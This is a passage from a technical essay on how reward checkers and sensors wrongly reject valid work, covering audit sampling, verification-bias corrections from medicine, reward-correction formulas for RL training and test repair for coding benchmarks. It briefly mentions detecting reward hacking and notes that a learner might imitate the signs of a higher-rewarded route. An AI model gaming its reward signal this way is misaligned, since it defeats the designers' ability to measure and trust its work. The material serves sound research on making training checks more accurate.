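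The limit rules out only methods that would work no matter what the correct answers were. A math log includes the responses, so anyone who knows from outside the log that 45° equals π/4 can see that a rejected answer is right. A pill bottle's record contains no evidence of a dose it failed to record, so an auditor has to collect that evidence while it still exists. Researchers in India did this by testing urine during unannounced home visits.

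Wrong rejections can also make a worsening model look as if it is improving. The appendix gives this relationship:

share correct = share accepted − share wrongly accepted + share wrongly rejected

Suppose a verifier checks 100 of a model's responses. It accepts 60, of which 5 are wrong, and rejects 40, of which 20 are right, so 75 responses are correct. After more training, it accepts 66 out of 100, of which 2 are wrong, and rejects 34, of which 5 are right, so 69 are correct. Someone who audited only the accepted responses would see more acceptances and fewer errors, and would miss the drop in correct responses.

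The paper's remedy is to audit accepted responses. In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the test responses, but only 2.2% of all test responses were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted responses during training and used the results to correct it, accuracy reached 95.2%. A limited number of trustworthy labels can make a large difference, but labels for accepted responses can't reveal valid work that the verifier rejects.

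### Planning the audit

The studies that checked adherence devices against drug tests suggest a procedure for other sensors too:

1. Before looking at any verdicts, list the plausible valid routes and decide which ones the designer would accept. For a pill bottle, these might include opening it for each dose, removing a day's doses together and filling a weekly organizer.
2. Draw random samples of both accepted and rejected cases, and note how many of each the full record contains.
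3. Have reviewers judge every sampled case by the same reference standard and note its route, without seeing the sensor's verdict.
4. Estimate the sensor's sensitivity for each route.

Reviewers shouldn't see the checker's verdict, because they may look harder for mistakes in an answer they know it rejected. They should also use the same standard for accepted and rejected cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the reference test, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of a clot. Using a weaker standard for patients a test cleared can make the test look more accurate than it is, because some missed cases are never found.

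### Weighting the sample

Suppose a sensor accepts 6,000 of 10,000 attempts and rejects 4,000. An auditor checks 200 acceptances and 400 rejections:

| | Valid, route A | Valid, route B | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **200 acceptances checked** | 180 | 14 | 6 |
| **Estimate for all 6,000 acceptances** | 5,400 | 420 | 180 |
| **400 rejections checked** | 12 | 68 | 320 |
| **Estimate for all 4,000 rejections** | 120 | 680 | 3,200 |
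| **Estimated sensitivity** | 98% | 38% | – |

If the auditor had checked only the rejections, they would have found that 80 of 400 (20%) were valid. That is the false omission rate, not the share of valid work that the sensor rejects.

Adding up the raw counts from both groups also gives the wrong answer. The sensor accepted 194 of the 274 valid cases in the sample, or 71%, but the auditor checked one in 10 rejections and only one in 30 acceptances. Each checked rejection therefore counts as 10 cases and each checked acceptance as 30. With these weights, overall sensitivity is 5,820 of 6,620, or 88%.

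Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. It usually distorts their results in the opposite direction, because doctors are more likely to order a reference test for patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 hypothetical patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan's sensitivity seems to be 91% (50 of 55 cancers).

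The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, applies the rates among checked cases to everyone with the same test result:

sensitivity = *Aa* / (*Aa* + *Rf*)

*A* is the number of positive results, or acceptances, and *R* is the number of negative results, or rejections. *a* is the share of checked positives with the disease, and *f* is the share of checked negatives with it. In the scan example, *Aa* is 100 × 50/75, or about 67, and *Rf* is 400 × 5/40, or 50, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

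The correction can be large in real data too. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, reanalyzed a study of a breast cancer test in which only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy. The test's sensitivity was 78.8% among those 88 patients. Begg and Greenes' method and weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection both lowered the estimate to 29.2%. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 45% for the first method and 18% to 55% for the second. For a liver scan, where more than half of the patients had the reference test, correction lowered sensitivity only from 89.5% to 83.6%.

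Both methods assume that, among cases with the same verdict, whether a case is checked doesn't depend on whether it is valid. If an auditor picks the rejected answers that look most promising, the sample will contain too many valid ones, and the weights can't correct for that. Random selection avoids this problem. The auditor can still check some types of case more often than others, as long as every case has a known chance of being selected. If that chance is very small, one unusual case can shift the whole estimate, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* warns about its own weighted audits.

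### When an audit finds few misses or none

Estimates become unstable when an audit finds only a few wrong rejections. Cronin and Vickers calculate that if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. They cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

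More checks don't necessarily help if they are in the wrong place. In simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, Cronin and Vickers found that checking 60% of participants gave very imprecise results when the checks rarely covered people with low test scores. Checking 10% gave better results when the checks were spread more evenly.

An audit that finds no valid work among the rejections can still set an upper limit on the false omission rate, the share of rejected work that is valid. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes the "rule of three" for drug trials that record no cases of a side effect. If none of *n* patients has the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. So if an auditor checks 300 random pieces of rejected work and finds none valid, the false omission rate is probably no higher than 1%. If it were 1%, the chance of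 finding no valid work among 300 pieces would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

What this means for sensitivity depends on how many cases the sensor accepts. Assume that all its acceptances are valid:

| Accepted | Rejected | Valid rejections, if 1% | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 99% |
| 50 | 9,950 | about 100 | 33% |

Checking 300 rejections and finding no valid work is reassuring when most attempts pass, but when almost all fail, as they may on hard problems, the sensor could still be rejecting two-thirds of the valid work. To be 95% confident that the sensor had rejected fewer than three valid cases, an auditor would have to check about 6,300 of the 9,950 rejections and find none that were valid.

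*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 300 checked rejections used route B, the limit for that route is 5%. If only 12 did, the limit is about 22% by the exact formula, which is more accurate than the rule for small samples. The limit doubles if reviewers recognize only half of the valid work they see.

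### Testing a checker with rewritten answers

Xin's rewritten reference answers can test a checker without reviewers. Each rewrite keeps the original meaning by construction, so a checker that rejects one has made an error. Rewrites that change the meaning, for example by adding one to a number, test for wrong acceptances in the same way.

Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic because some forms, such as sets and intervals, were rare in the existing collections. Running the rewrites through four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts. Two of the checkers were settings of the same program, Math-Verify. These are the results for the meaning-preserving rewrites each checker is supposed to handle:

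| Checker | Accepted | Returned a verdict | Accepted, if it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-Math text normalizer** | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| **Cascade of text, number and algebra checks** | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| **Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting** | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| **Math-Verify, plain-expression setting** | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The checkers in this range, from 53.8% to 95.2%, were tested on somewhat different rewrites, because the table leaves out types of rewrite outside a checker's stated scope. Xin nevertheless describes the inputs as identical. Without the synthetic answers, the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the text normalizer. The differences are still large, and the two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the same 31,266 rewrites.

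Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under Math-Verify's default setting and 74.1% under its plain-expression setting. Both settings rejected 1/2, written as a LaTeX fraction, when a period or a line break followed it. Ignoring a final period is much easier than interpreting LaTeX, the difficulty cited in an earlier explanation of such failures.

These percentages also depend on the mix of tests. About half of the rewrites for the default setting changed only spaces or punctuation, and it rejected 37.2% of those. It also rejected 37.5% of the rewrites in set notation, but there were only 634 of them. A model that often answers with sets and rarely adds a stray period would have its answers wrongly rejected for different reasons. In Xu and colleagues' study of real model answers, the most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language.

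The test is better at showing which forms of a correct answer a checker can't handle than at estimating how often the checker will reject real work, because a model may seldom write the forms that cause most of the failures. Xin calls the results a lower bound on how often checkers reject correct answers from real models, but they could overstate that rate for the same reason.

Xin also separates rejecting an answer from failing to judge it. The cascade accepted every rewrite it judged, but returned no verdict on the 12.7% it couldn't parse. A training program that gives a zero whenever the checker crashes penalizes the learner in both cases. But the cascade needs a better parser, while the other checkers need better rules for comparing answers. Counting crashes as rejections could also make a checker look better than it is, since one that crashed on every wrong answer would seem to have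 a false-positive rate of zero.

### Checking accepted and rejected work by hand

Researchers have to examine real outputs to find out how often a checker rejects valid work. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* for a system that trains models to disprove false mathematical claims. They created each claim by removing one condition from a theorem. The model gives a counterexample as a line of Python code, and a short program written by Gemini 3.1 Pro checks whether the counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion.

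The researchers first planned to test the checking programs' code. They gave this up because many programs used shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but work on the cases that actually arise. Instead, one of them judged 177 model outputs independently of the checker:

| | Judged valid | Judged invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checker accepted** | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| **Checker rejected** | 2 | 74 | 76 |

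The checker and the researcher agreed on 97.7% of the outputs. Of the 76 outputs the checker rejected, the researcher judged 2 valid, a false omission rate of 2.6%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 9%. Sensitivity again depends on how often the checker accepts outputs overall. At an acceptance rate of 50%, roughly that of the models after reinforcement learning, these results imply a sensitivity of about 97%.

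In one of the two wrong rejections, the model had found a valid counterexample but wrote "Matrix", as the instructions had shown, where the checker required "sympy.Matrix". In the other, the claim was still true after the researchers removed the condition. The model correctly answered that no counterexample existed, but the checker required one.

The researcher also noted several rejected outputs that had the right mathematics but the wrong Python, including other uses of "Matrix" for "sympy.Matrix", and counted these rejections as correct. Someone who cared only about the mathematics would count them as mistakes. Only nine of the 76 rejections have written notes, so it's unclear how much this would change the result. Defining valid work before the audit starts would avoid the ambiguity, and a second reviewer could show how often people disagree.

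The audit is also limited because 146 of the 177 outputs came from models trained against this checker. If the checker rejects some valid answers, those models might already have stopped producing them. The audit is therefore good evidence that the checker works on what these models now write, but weaker evidence that it would work on what other models might write.

### Looking for routes nobody has listed

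A random sample of rejected work can reveal unexpected valid methods if reviewers describe how each valid piece was done instead of choosing from a fixed list. But the sample may miss rare methods, so auditors also need ways to decide where to look.

One way to find valid work that a sensor rejects is to run a second sensor and examine the cases where the two disagree. This works only if their blind spots differ. Xin's text normalizer and cascade disagreed on 0.4% of the rewrites that both judged. But the normalizer rejected every rewrite in set notation and every unreduced fraction, and the cascade returned no verdict on any of them, so an auditor who looked only for conflicting verdicts would have missed these rejections. Language models used as judges can also share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two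 independent judges.

The auditor should therefore check some cases that both sensors rejected, as well as the disagreements. Each combination of verdicts then needs its own weight, because the auditor may have checked half of the disagreements but only 1% of the shared rejections. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension of Begg and Greenes' method for this situation, which medical researchers face when several screening tests determine who gets the reference test.

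Auditors can also examine groups of similar rejections. If many software patches fail with the same import error, the tests may require a particular function name. The Mumbai TB patients who rarely called but completed treatment were concentrated at certain centers, so auditors could start there when asking how people took their pills. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* mentions a method for detecting reward hacking that groups responses by their gradients (the changes each would make to the model), then labels each group after someone inspects a few examples. Auditors could try the same method on rejected responses.

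A model's behavior changes during training, so one audit isn't enough. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They acknowledge that little research has tracked verifier errors during training.

Auditors should also save outputs from the beginning of training, including rejected ones. If the learner has nearly stopped using a route by the end, a new sample will contain too few examples of it to test the sensor. The auditor can use the saved outputs instead, and can also test any repaired sensor on them before training resumes.

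## Correcting scores and rewards for known error rates

Once an audit has estimated a sensor's error rates, a designer can correct its output arithmetically without changing the sensor. One pair of error rates can be enough to correct an average score. Correcting with that pair can also undo some of the damage that random errors do in training, but it doesn't change which route a learner prefers.

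### From the observed rate to the true rate

The share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of how common a disease is, as Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. Some of the positives are healthy, and some sick people test negative:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

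true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the study that checked 99DOTS calls against urine tests, 396 of 597 patients (66%) had reported a dose. The calls had a sensitivity of 70.1% and a specificity of 61.1%, so the corrected rate is

(0.663 + 0.611 − 1) / (0.701 + 0.611 − 1) = 0.274 / 0.312 = 88%

This is exactly the share of patients with isoniazid in their urine, but the match doesn't test the formula, because the error rates came from the same 597 patients. The formula is useful when a program has call records but no urine tests and can use error rates from a study that had both.

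Borrowed error rates can be badly wrong. Zary and colleagues found sensitivities between 70% and 94% in studies of phone-call sleeves. If the sensitivity in the example were 94% and the specificity stayed the same, the correction would turn 66% into 50% instead of 88%.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides by a number below 1. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

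[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *s*(1 − *s*)*t*²/*v* + *c*(1 − *c*)(1 − *t*)²/*w*] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* people and *t* is the corrected rate. The sensitivity *s* is estimated from *v* people known to be positive, and the specificity *c* from *w* people known to be negative. Suppose a program finds that 66% of 1,000 patients have reported a dose, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Correcting that figure with the Indian error rates gives 88%, but the margin grows to about 15 points, even if those rates apply perfectly to the program's patients.

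Edwards and colleagues work through an example with a still less certain result. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test with a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which the validation study estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

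### What an average rate does to subgroups

The 99DOTS calls missed more of the doses taken by patients with HIV. The table shows what happens if an analyst ignores this and uses the error rates of the whole sample for both groups:

| | Reported a dose | Corrected with the overall error rates | Isoniazid in urine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients with HIV** | 60% | 67% | 83% |
| **Patients without HIV** | 72% | 107% | 93% |
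| **All patients** | 66% | 88% | 88% |

The overall figure is right only because the two errors cancel. An analyst can at least tell from the impossible rate of 107% that the error rates don't fit the group. But 67% is plausible, so a clinic might conclude that a third of its patients with HIV had stopped taking their medicine.

The correction also makes the comparison between the groups less accurate. The true gap was about 10 points, and the gap in the uncorrected call records was 12. Dividing by 0.312 more than triples any difference, so the corrected gap is 40 points.

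With each group's own error rates, as published by Thomas and colleagues, the formula gives 84% for patients with HIV and 92% for the others, both within rounding error of the urine results. Edwards and colleagues advise using separate rates wherever accuracy differs between groups. But separate rates are based on fewer people, so they are less certain.

Applying the same correction to every group can't fix their ranking either. In the review of web agents described earlier, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o on WebArena under the official checks but lower under the experts' review. As long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, the formula turns a higher observed score into a higher corrected score, so using one pair of error rates for both models could not have reversed the official ranking.

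### Correcting each reward

The same formula works on a single reward. Let *m* be the false-negative rate and *f* the false-positive rate, so that *J* = 1 − *m* − *f*. A correct response earns an average of 1 − *m* and a wrong one an average of *f*. To make these averages 1 and 0, subtract *f* from every score and divide by *J*:

corrected reward = (score − *f*) / *J*

If the checker rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, *J* is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. An accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct response averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a backward correction.

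The correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because normalizing the scores within each group removes any added constant and any positive scaling factor. El Mansouri and colleagues solve this either by using Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or by dividing by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without checker errors.

Dr. GRPO still subtracts the group's mean, which removes *f*, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*. These larger advantages can make up for the slower learning that random errors cause, and they restore the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. In the earlier example, where the checker missed half of the correct answers, doubling the rewards would bring the final accuracy back from 75% to 97%.

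El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction on grade-school math problems, using Dr. GRPO. The simulated checker rejected 20% of correct answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones:

| Model | Source of rewards | No correction | With correction | Perfect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | Simulated checker | 69.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | Simulated checker | 59.8% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
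| **Qwen3-0.6B** | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% | – |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% | – |
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | Llama-based reward model | 72.6% | 74.9% | – |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | Llama-based reward model | 64.0% | 68.5% | – |

The correction helped in every case, but it often recovered only part of the loss. On harder competition problems, the same simulated errors lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 52.2% to 39.5%, and the correction raised it to 45.2%. On programming tasks, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction improved one model's score by 1.5 points and the other's by 0.1.

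Surprisingly, the corrected Llama model did better than the one trained on perfect rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction may also act as regularization, which helps a model generalize. Alternatively, the larger advantages may have suited this model, in which case they might have helped with perfect rewards too.

One of their comparisons suggests that chance could explain some of the smaller gains. They trained Qwen3-0.6B using ordinary GRPO with corrected rewards, but still divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. By their mathematics, the correction should have made no difference. Yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with the Llama-based reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with AceMath. They take the drop as evidence that the standard deviation also needs adjusting, but two equivalent methods should differ only through randomness or software details.

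The researchers estimated the error rates from a calibration set of about 1,494 examples, half of them correct. By their formula, a set of this size is enough to estimate *J* to within about 18% for AceMath and 24% for the Llama-based model, with 95% confidence. The number of examples needed for a given relative precision grows with 1/*J*², so the worst checkers need the most calibration examples. The researchers used one pair of rates for all problems and left to future work the case where rates vary with the problem or its difficulty.

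### A correction that needs only the miss rate

False-positive rates can be hard to estimate, and the backward correction becomes unstable when *J* is small. Cai and colleagues therefore also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. It weights the responses so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker.

The simplest weights that do this are *m* for an accepted response and −(1 − *m*) for a rejected one. A correct response is accepted with probability 1 − *m*, so its average weight is

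(1 − *m*) × *m* − *m* × (1 − *m*) = 0

A wrong response is accepted with probability *f*, so its average weight is

*f* × *m* − (1 − *f*) × (1 − *m*) = −*J*

On average, training acts directly only on wrong responses, making them less likely. Correct responses then become more likely because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. The false-positive rate affects only the size of this effect.

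If the checker never rejects a correct answer, *m* is 0, so acceptances get no weight and the model learns only from rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar argument for checkers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances often aren't. It treats rejected responses as trusted counterexamples and accepted ones as unlabeled. This method would be a poor choice for a sensor with a blind spot, because the sensor's rejections include valid work.

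To estimate *m* during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the rule-based checker's rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough. Suppose the rules accept 600 of 1,000 responses, all correctly, and reject 400. The small model rechecks 40 of the rejections and finds 6 correct, which implies about 60 correct responses among all 400. The rules have therefore rejected about 60 of 660 correct responses, a false-negative rate of about 9%.

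The estimate is less reliable when most responses fail. If the rules correctly accept 50 responses and correctly reject 950, a small model that approves 2% of wrong answers will mark about 19 of the rejected responses as correct. The estimated false-negative rate will then be 19/69, or about 28%, when the true rate is zero.

Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains over rule-based rewards were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues found that models trained with the forward correction learned faster than those trained with the backward one, and that their training remained stable with more errors.

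### Why one correction can't change the preferred route

The format experiment shows that a correction based on an average miss rate can raise accuracy even when the misses are systematic. The higher accuracy doesn't show that the model kept using the formats the checker rejected, since it may have switched to others.

Both corrections give every accepted response one value and every rejected response a lower one. Call these values *a* + *b* and *b*, where *a* is positive. If the sensor accepts a share *P* of a route's attempts, the route earns an average of *aP* + *b*. The difference between two routes is then

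(*aP*<sub>B</sub> + *b*) − (*aP*<sub>A</sub> + *b*) = *a*(*P*<sub>B</sub> − *P*<sub>A</sub>)

Since *a* is positive, the correction does not change which route earns more reward. In GRPO, *a* and *b* may differ between groups of attempts, but the same argument holds within each group.

In the earlier two-route example, the sensor has an overall sensitivity of 83% for a learner that uses both routes equally. Dividing each route's reward by that figure gives:

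| | Uncorrected reward | Divided by overall sensitivity | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Route A** | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| **Route B** | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| **Average** | 0.665 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The average is now correct, as it was for the 99DOTS patients, but the learner still moves toward the worse route. The correction widens the gap in favor of route A from 0.07 to 0.08. If the designer keeps estimating the sensitivity during training, the estimate will rise toward 100% as the learner stops using route B, and the correction will gradually disappear.

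The error rate has to depend on how the learner solved the problem. Using a different rate for each problem, as El Mansouri and colleagues suggest for future work, wouldn't help here because both routes solve the same problem.

### When the errors depend on the question

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested the forward correction against errors that weren't random. The checker's software worked correctly, but some of the reference answers were wrong.

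Earlier studies had reported that training on entirely wrong reference answers worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that many of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original reference listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form. After they removed these answers, which made up 16.4% of the data, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points lower on competition problems than one trained on correct answers. Wrong answers had seemed less harmful than they were partly because a checker had marked correct answers as wrong.

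They then trained a model with half the reference answers wrong and gave the forward correction the true error rates. They also tried four other modified versions of GRPO. None consistently beat the ordinary version, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct references.

The forward correction did no better on human errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and fixed errors in 372. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the fixed ones. With the correction, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3 points, and one model scored significantly lower than it did without the correction.

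Zhu and Kang point out that the correction assumes errors are random, whereas whether a reference is wrong depends on the question. In the math experiment, the wrong references came from the model's own mistakes, so for a question with such a reference, the checker always rejects the correct answer and accepts a mistake the model tends to make. Any correction that rewards accepted answers more than rejected ones will still favor the mistake, even if the designer knows that exactly half of the references are wrong.

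These results are only indirect evidence about blind spots, because a wrong reference answer both rejects the right answer and rewards a particular wrong one. A sensor that only misses valid work should do less damage. But in both cases the errors are concentrated, and an average error rate doesn't show where.

### A separate rate for each route

If the designer knows the sensitivity on each route, dividing each accepted reward by the sensitivity of its own route corrects the ranking. A route with success rate *q* and sensitivity *s* earns a reward of 1/*s* in a share *sq* of attempts, so its average reward is

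*sq* × (1/*s*) = *q*

This is 0.70/1.00 = 0.70 for route A and 0.63/0.70 = 0.90 for route B, so the learner now moves toward the better route. If the sensor also accepts some failures, the designer can apply the backward correction to each route using that route's own *m* and *f*.

GRPO's normalization doesn't cancel this correction, because the correction factor differs between routes in the same group. In the earlier group of 20 attempts, the average advantage was +0.10 for route A and −0.10 for route B. The corrected rewards change these to −0.13 and +0.13. The three successes that the sensor missed still get an advantage of about −1.3 each, because they can't be identified. The correction makes up for them by raising the advantage of the six registered successes on route B from about +0.7 to about +1.1 each.

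This makes the rewards more variable. The variance of the corrected reward for a single attempt is *q*/*s* − *q*². For a route that succeeds 90% of the time, it rises quickly as sensitivity falls:

| Sensitivity on route B | Reward for a registered success | Variance | Attempts needed to estimate the success rate with a standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 1.00 | 0.09 | 36 |
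| **70%** | 1.43 | 0.48 | 190 |
| **15%** | 6.67 | 5.19 | 2,080 |
| **1%** | 100 | 89.2 | 35,700 |

At a sensitivity of 1%, nearly all attempts on the route earn nothing, while the rare success that the sensor detects earns 100. A few detected successes could dominate an update, and a learner that rarely uses the route might stop using it before the sensor detects any. A designer could cap the reward to keep training stable, but this would again undervalue the route.

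Low sensitivity also makes small mistakes in the estimate more serious. If the true sensitivity is 15% and the designer's estimate is 20%, route B's average reward is 0.135/0.20, or 0.68, which puts it just below route A again. If the estimate is 10%, the average is 1.35, and route B would score higher than a route that always succeeded. Such mistakes are likely when audits cover a route the learner seldom uses.

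The designer must also be able to tell which route an accepted piece of work took. This is easy for answer formats, which are visible in the response, but harder for a pill bottle, because an opening looks the same whether the patient took out one dose or two. If the rule for recognizing the route is crude, a learner might imitate the signs of the route with the higher reward.

The method fails completely when sensitivity is zero. No success on the route ever registers, so there is no accepted reward to increase. The route earns the same zeros whether it always succeeds or never does, so no calculation from those zeros can distinguish these cases. More generally, Edwards and colleagues explain that when a test is equally likely to be positive for people with and without the disease, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is zero and the test results contain no information about the true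 rate.

Evidence from outside the sensor can reveal valid work that the sensor misses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* corrects training with weighted random audits of accepted responses, and a designer could audit rejections the same way. Suppose reviewers check a random 10% of rejected work and give a reward of 10 for each valid piece. A route that succeeds 90% of the time, but that the sensor never detects, will then earn an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.90. A perfect sensor would give the same average, but the variance with audits is 8.19, about 90 times as high. The advantage of audits is that the designer sets the audit rate and so knows it exactly, and reviewers don't have to identify the route.

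## Changing the sensor or the meaning of silence

If a sensor never registers a legitimate behavior, no calculation can recover that behavior from the sensor's output. A designer who finds such a behavior has to change either the sensor or how the reward treats a missing signal. Most of these changes make the system accept more behaviors, and each can introduce a new kind of error.

### Checking rejected cases a second time

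The least disruptive repair is to keep the old sensor and add a second one that checks only what the first rejects. A case passes if either sensor accepts it. TinyV and Huang and colleagues' hybrid checker both work this way.

Suppose the first sensor accepts 80% of valid cases and 2% of invalid ones. Of the cases it rejects, the second accepts 70% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones. The table gives the results for two invented batches of 1,000 attempts, one in which half the work is valid and one in which only 5% is:

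| | Valid (500) | Invalid (500) | Valid (50) | Invalid (950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First sensor accepts** | 400 | 10 | 40 | 19 |
| **Second sensor adds** | 70 | 49 | 7 | 93 |
| **Total accepted** | 470 | 59 | 47 | 112 |

In both batches, sensitivity rises from 80% to 94% and specificity falls from 98% to 88%. But the second sensor recovers 70 valid cases for 49 invalid ones in the first batch, and only 7 for 93 in the second. The exchange is worth making if

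valid cases recovered × harm of a wrong rejection > invalid cases let in × harm of a wrong acceptance

In the second batch, a wrong rejection would have to do more than 13 times as much harm as a wrong acceptance.

When errors are random, the index *J* offers a rough test for training. Let *s* and *c* be the first sensor's sensitivity and specificity. If the second sensor recovers a share *q* of the missed valid cases and lets in a share *g* of the rejected invalid ones, *J* rises when

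(1 − *s*) × *q* > *c* × *g*

Here 0.14 exceeds 0.098, so *J* rises slightly. If the first sensor had missed only 5% of valid work, the left side would be 0.035 and the second check would lower *J*.

When a sensor has a blind spot, the effect of a second check has to be calculated separately for each route. In the earlier two-route example, the sensor misses 30% of the successes on route B, the better route. A second check that accepts no failures gives route B the higher reward if it recovers 26% of the missed successes. If the check accepts 10% of failures, it has to recover 33%, because route A fails more often and so gains more reward from the accepted failures.

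The second sensor must also have a different blind spot. Two sensors that each miss 30% of valid work will together miss 9% if their errors are independent, but 30% if they miss the same cases. For example, a second bottle-cap sensor would still miss doses that a patient took out earlier and carried in a pocket.

Gupta and Joshi report that better checkers often improve training less than their accuracy suggests. The xVerify checker classified answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify, but using it for rewards raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. They also note that studies of stronger checkers rarely report how often those checkers accept wrong answers. For a second checker that runs only on answers the first has rejected, the useful figure is how often it accepts wrong answers within that group.

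### Testing the result instead of the route

A designer can often avoid the problem by measuring what the work achieves. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a training task in which a program's help screen omits one of the program's options. The test calls the function that prints the help text and requires it to return the text too. An AI judge wrote a fix that added the option to the screen, as the user had asked, but the fix received zero reward. A test of the result would run the help command and check that the option appears in the output.

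Loosening a test can make it too weak. When Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen strict tests, they kept a new version only if the unfixed code still failed, the original fix passed, and patches that had passed before still did. The model produced acceptable versions for 93 of 108 tasks and declined to change the other 15. But only the first check guards against a test that is too weak, and it is easy to satisfy. One loosened test for Pylint accepts any absolute path that contains the program's name, so a wrong path such as "/tmp/pylint" would pass.

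A set of known wrong patches would make a better guard. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that creates plausible wrong patches, finds those that pass the existing tests, and adds tests that they fail. The method also tries to keep new tests from depending on incidental details of the original fix. That precaution matters because, in a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the original fix.

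The repairer should also be free to leave a test alone. When Aggarwal and Hu's model had that option and no findings from the judges, it didn't loosen the tests for any of the 79 comparison tasks. When they required it to loosen something, it produced weaker tests for 76 of them. Since the model had already approved these tests as a judge, its leaving them unchanged isn't independent evidence that they were fair.

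The largest measured effect of test repair comes from Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, a benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 programming languages that other benchmarks seldom cover. An AI solver attempts each task, AI judges look for faults in the tests and the description, and a repair agent revises them. This took an average of 4.2 rounds. For 63 tasks, the description never changed, so the researchers could run the same patches against the old and new tests:

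| Model | Passed the old tests | Passed the repaired tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 29.1% | 67.2% |
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 15.2% | 31.0% |

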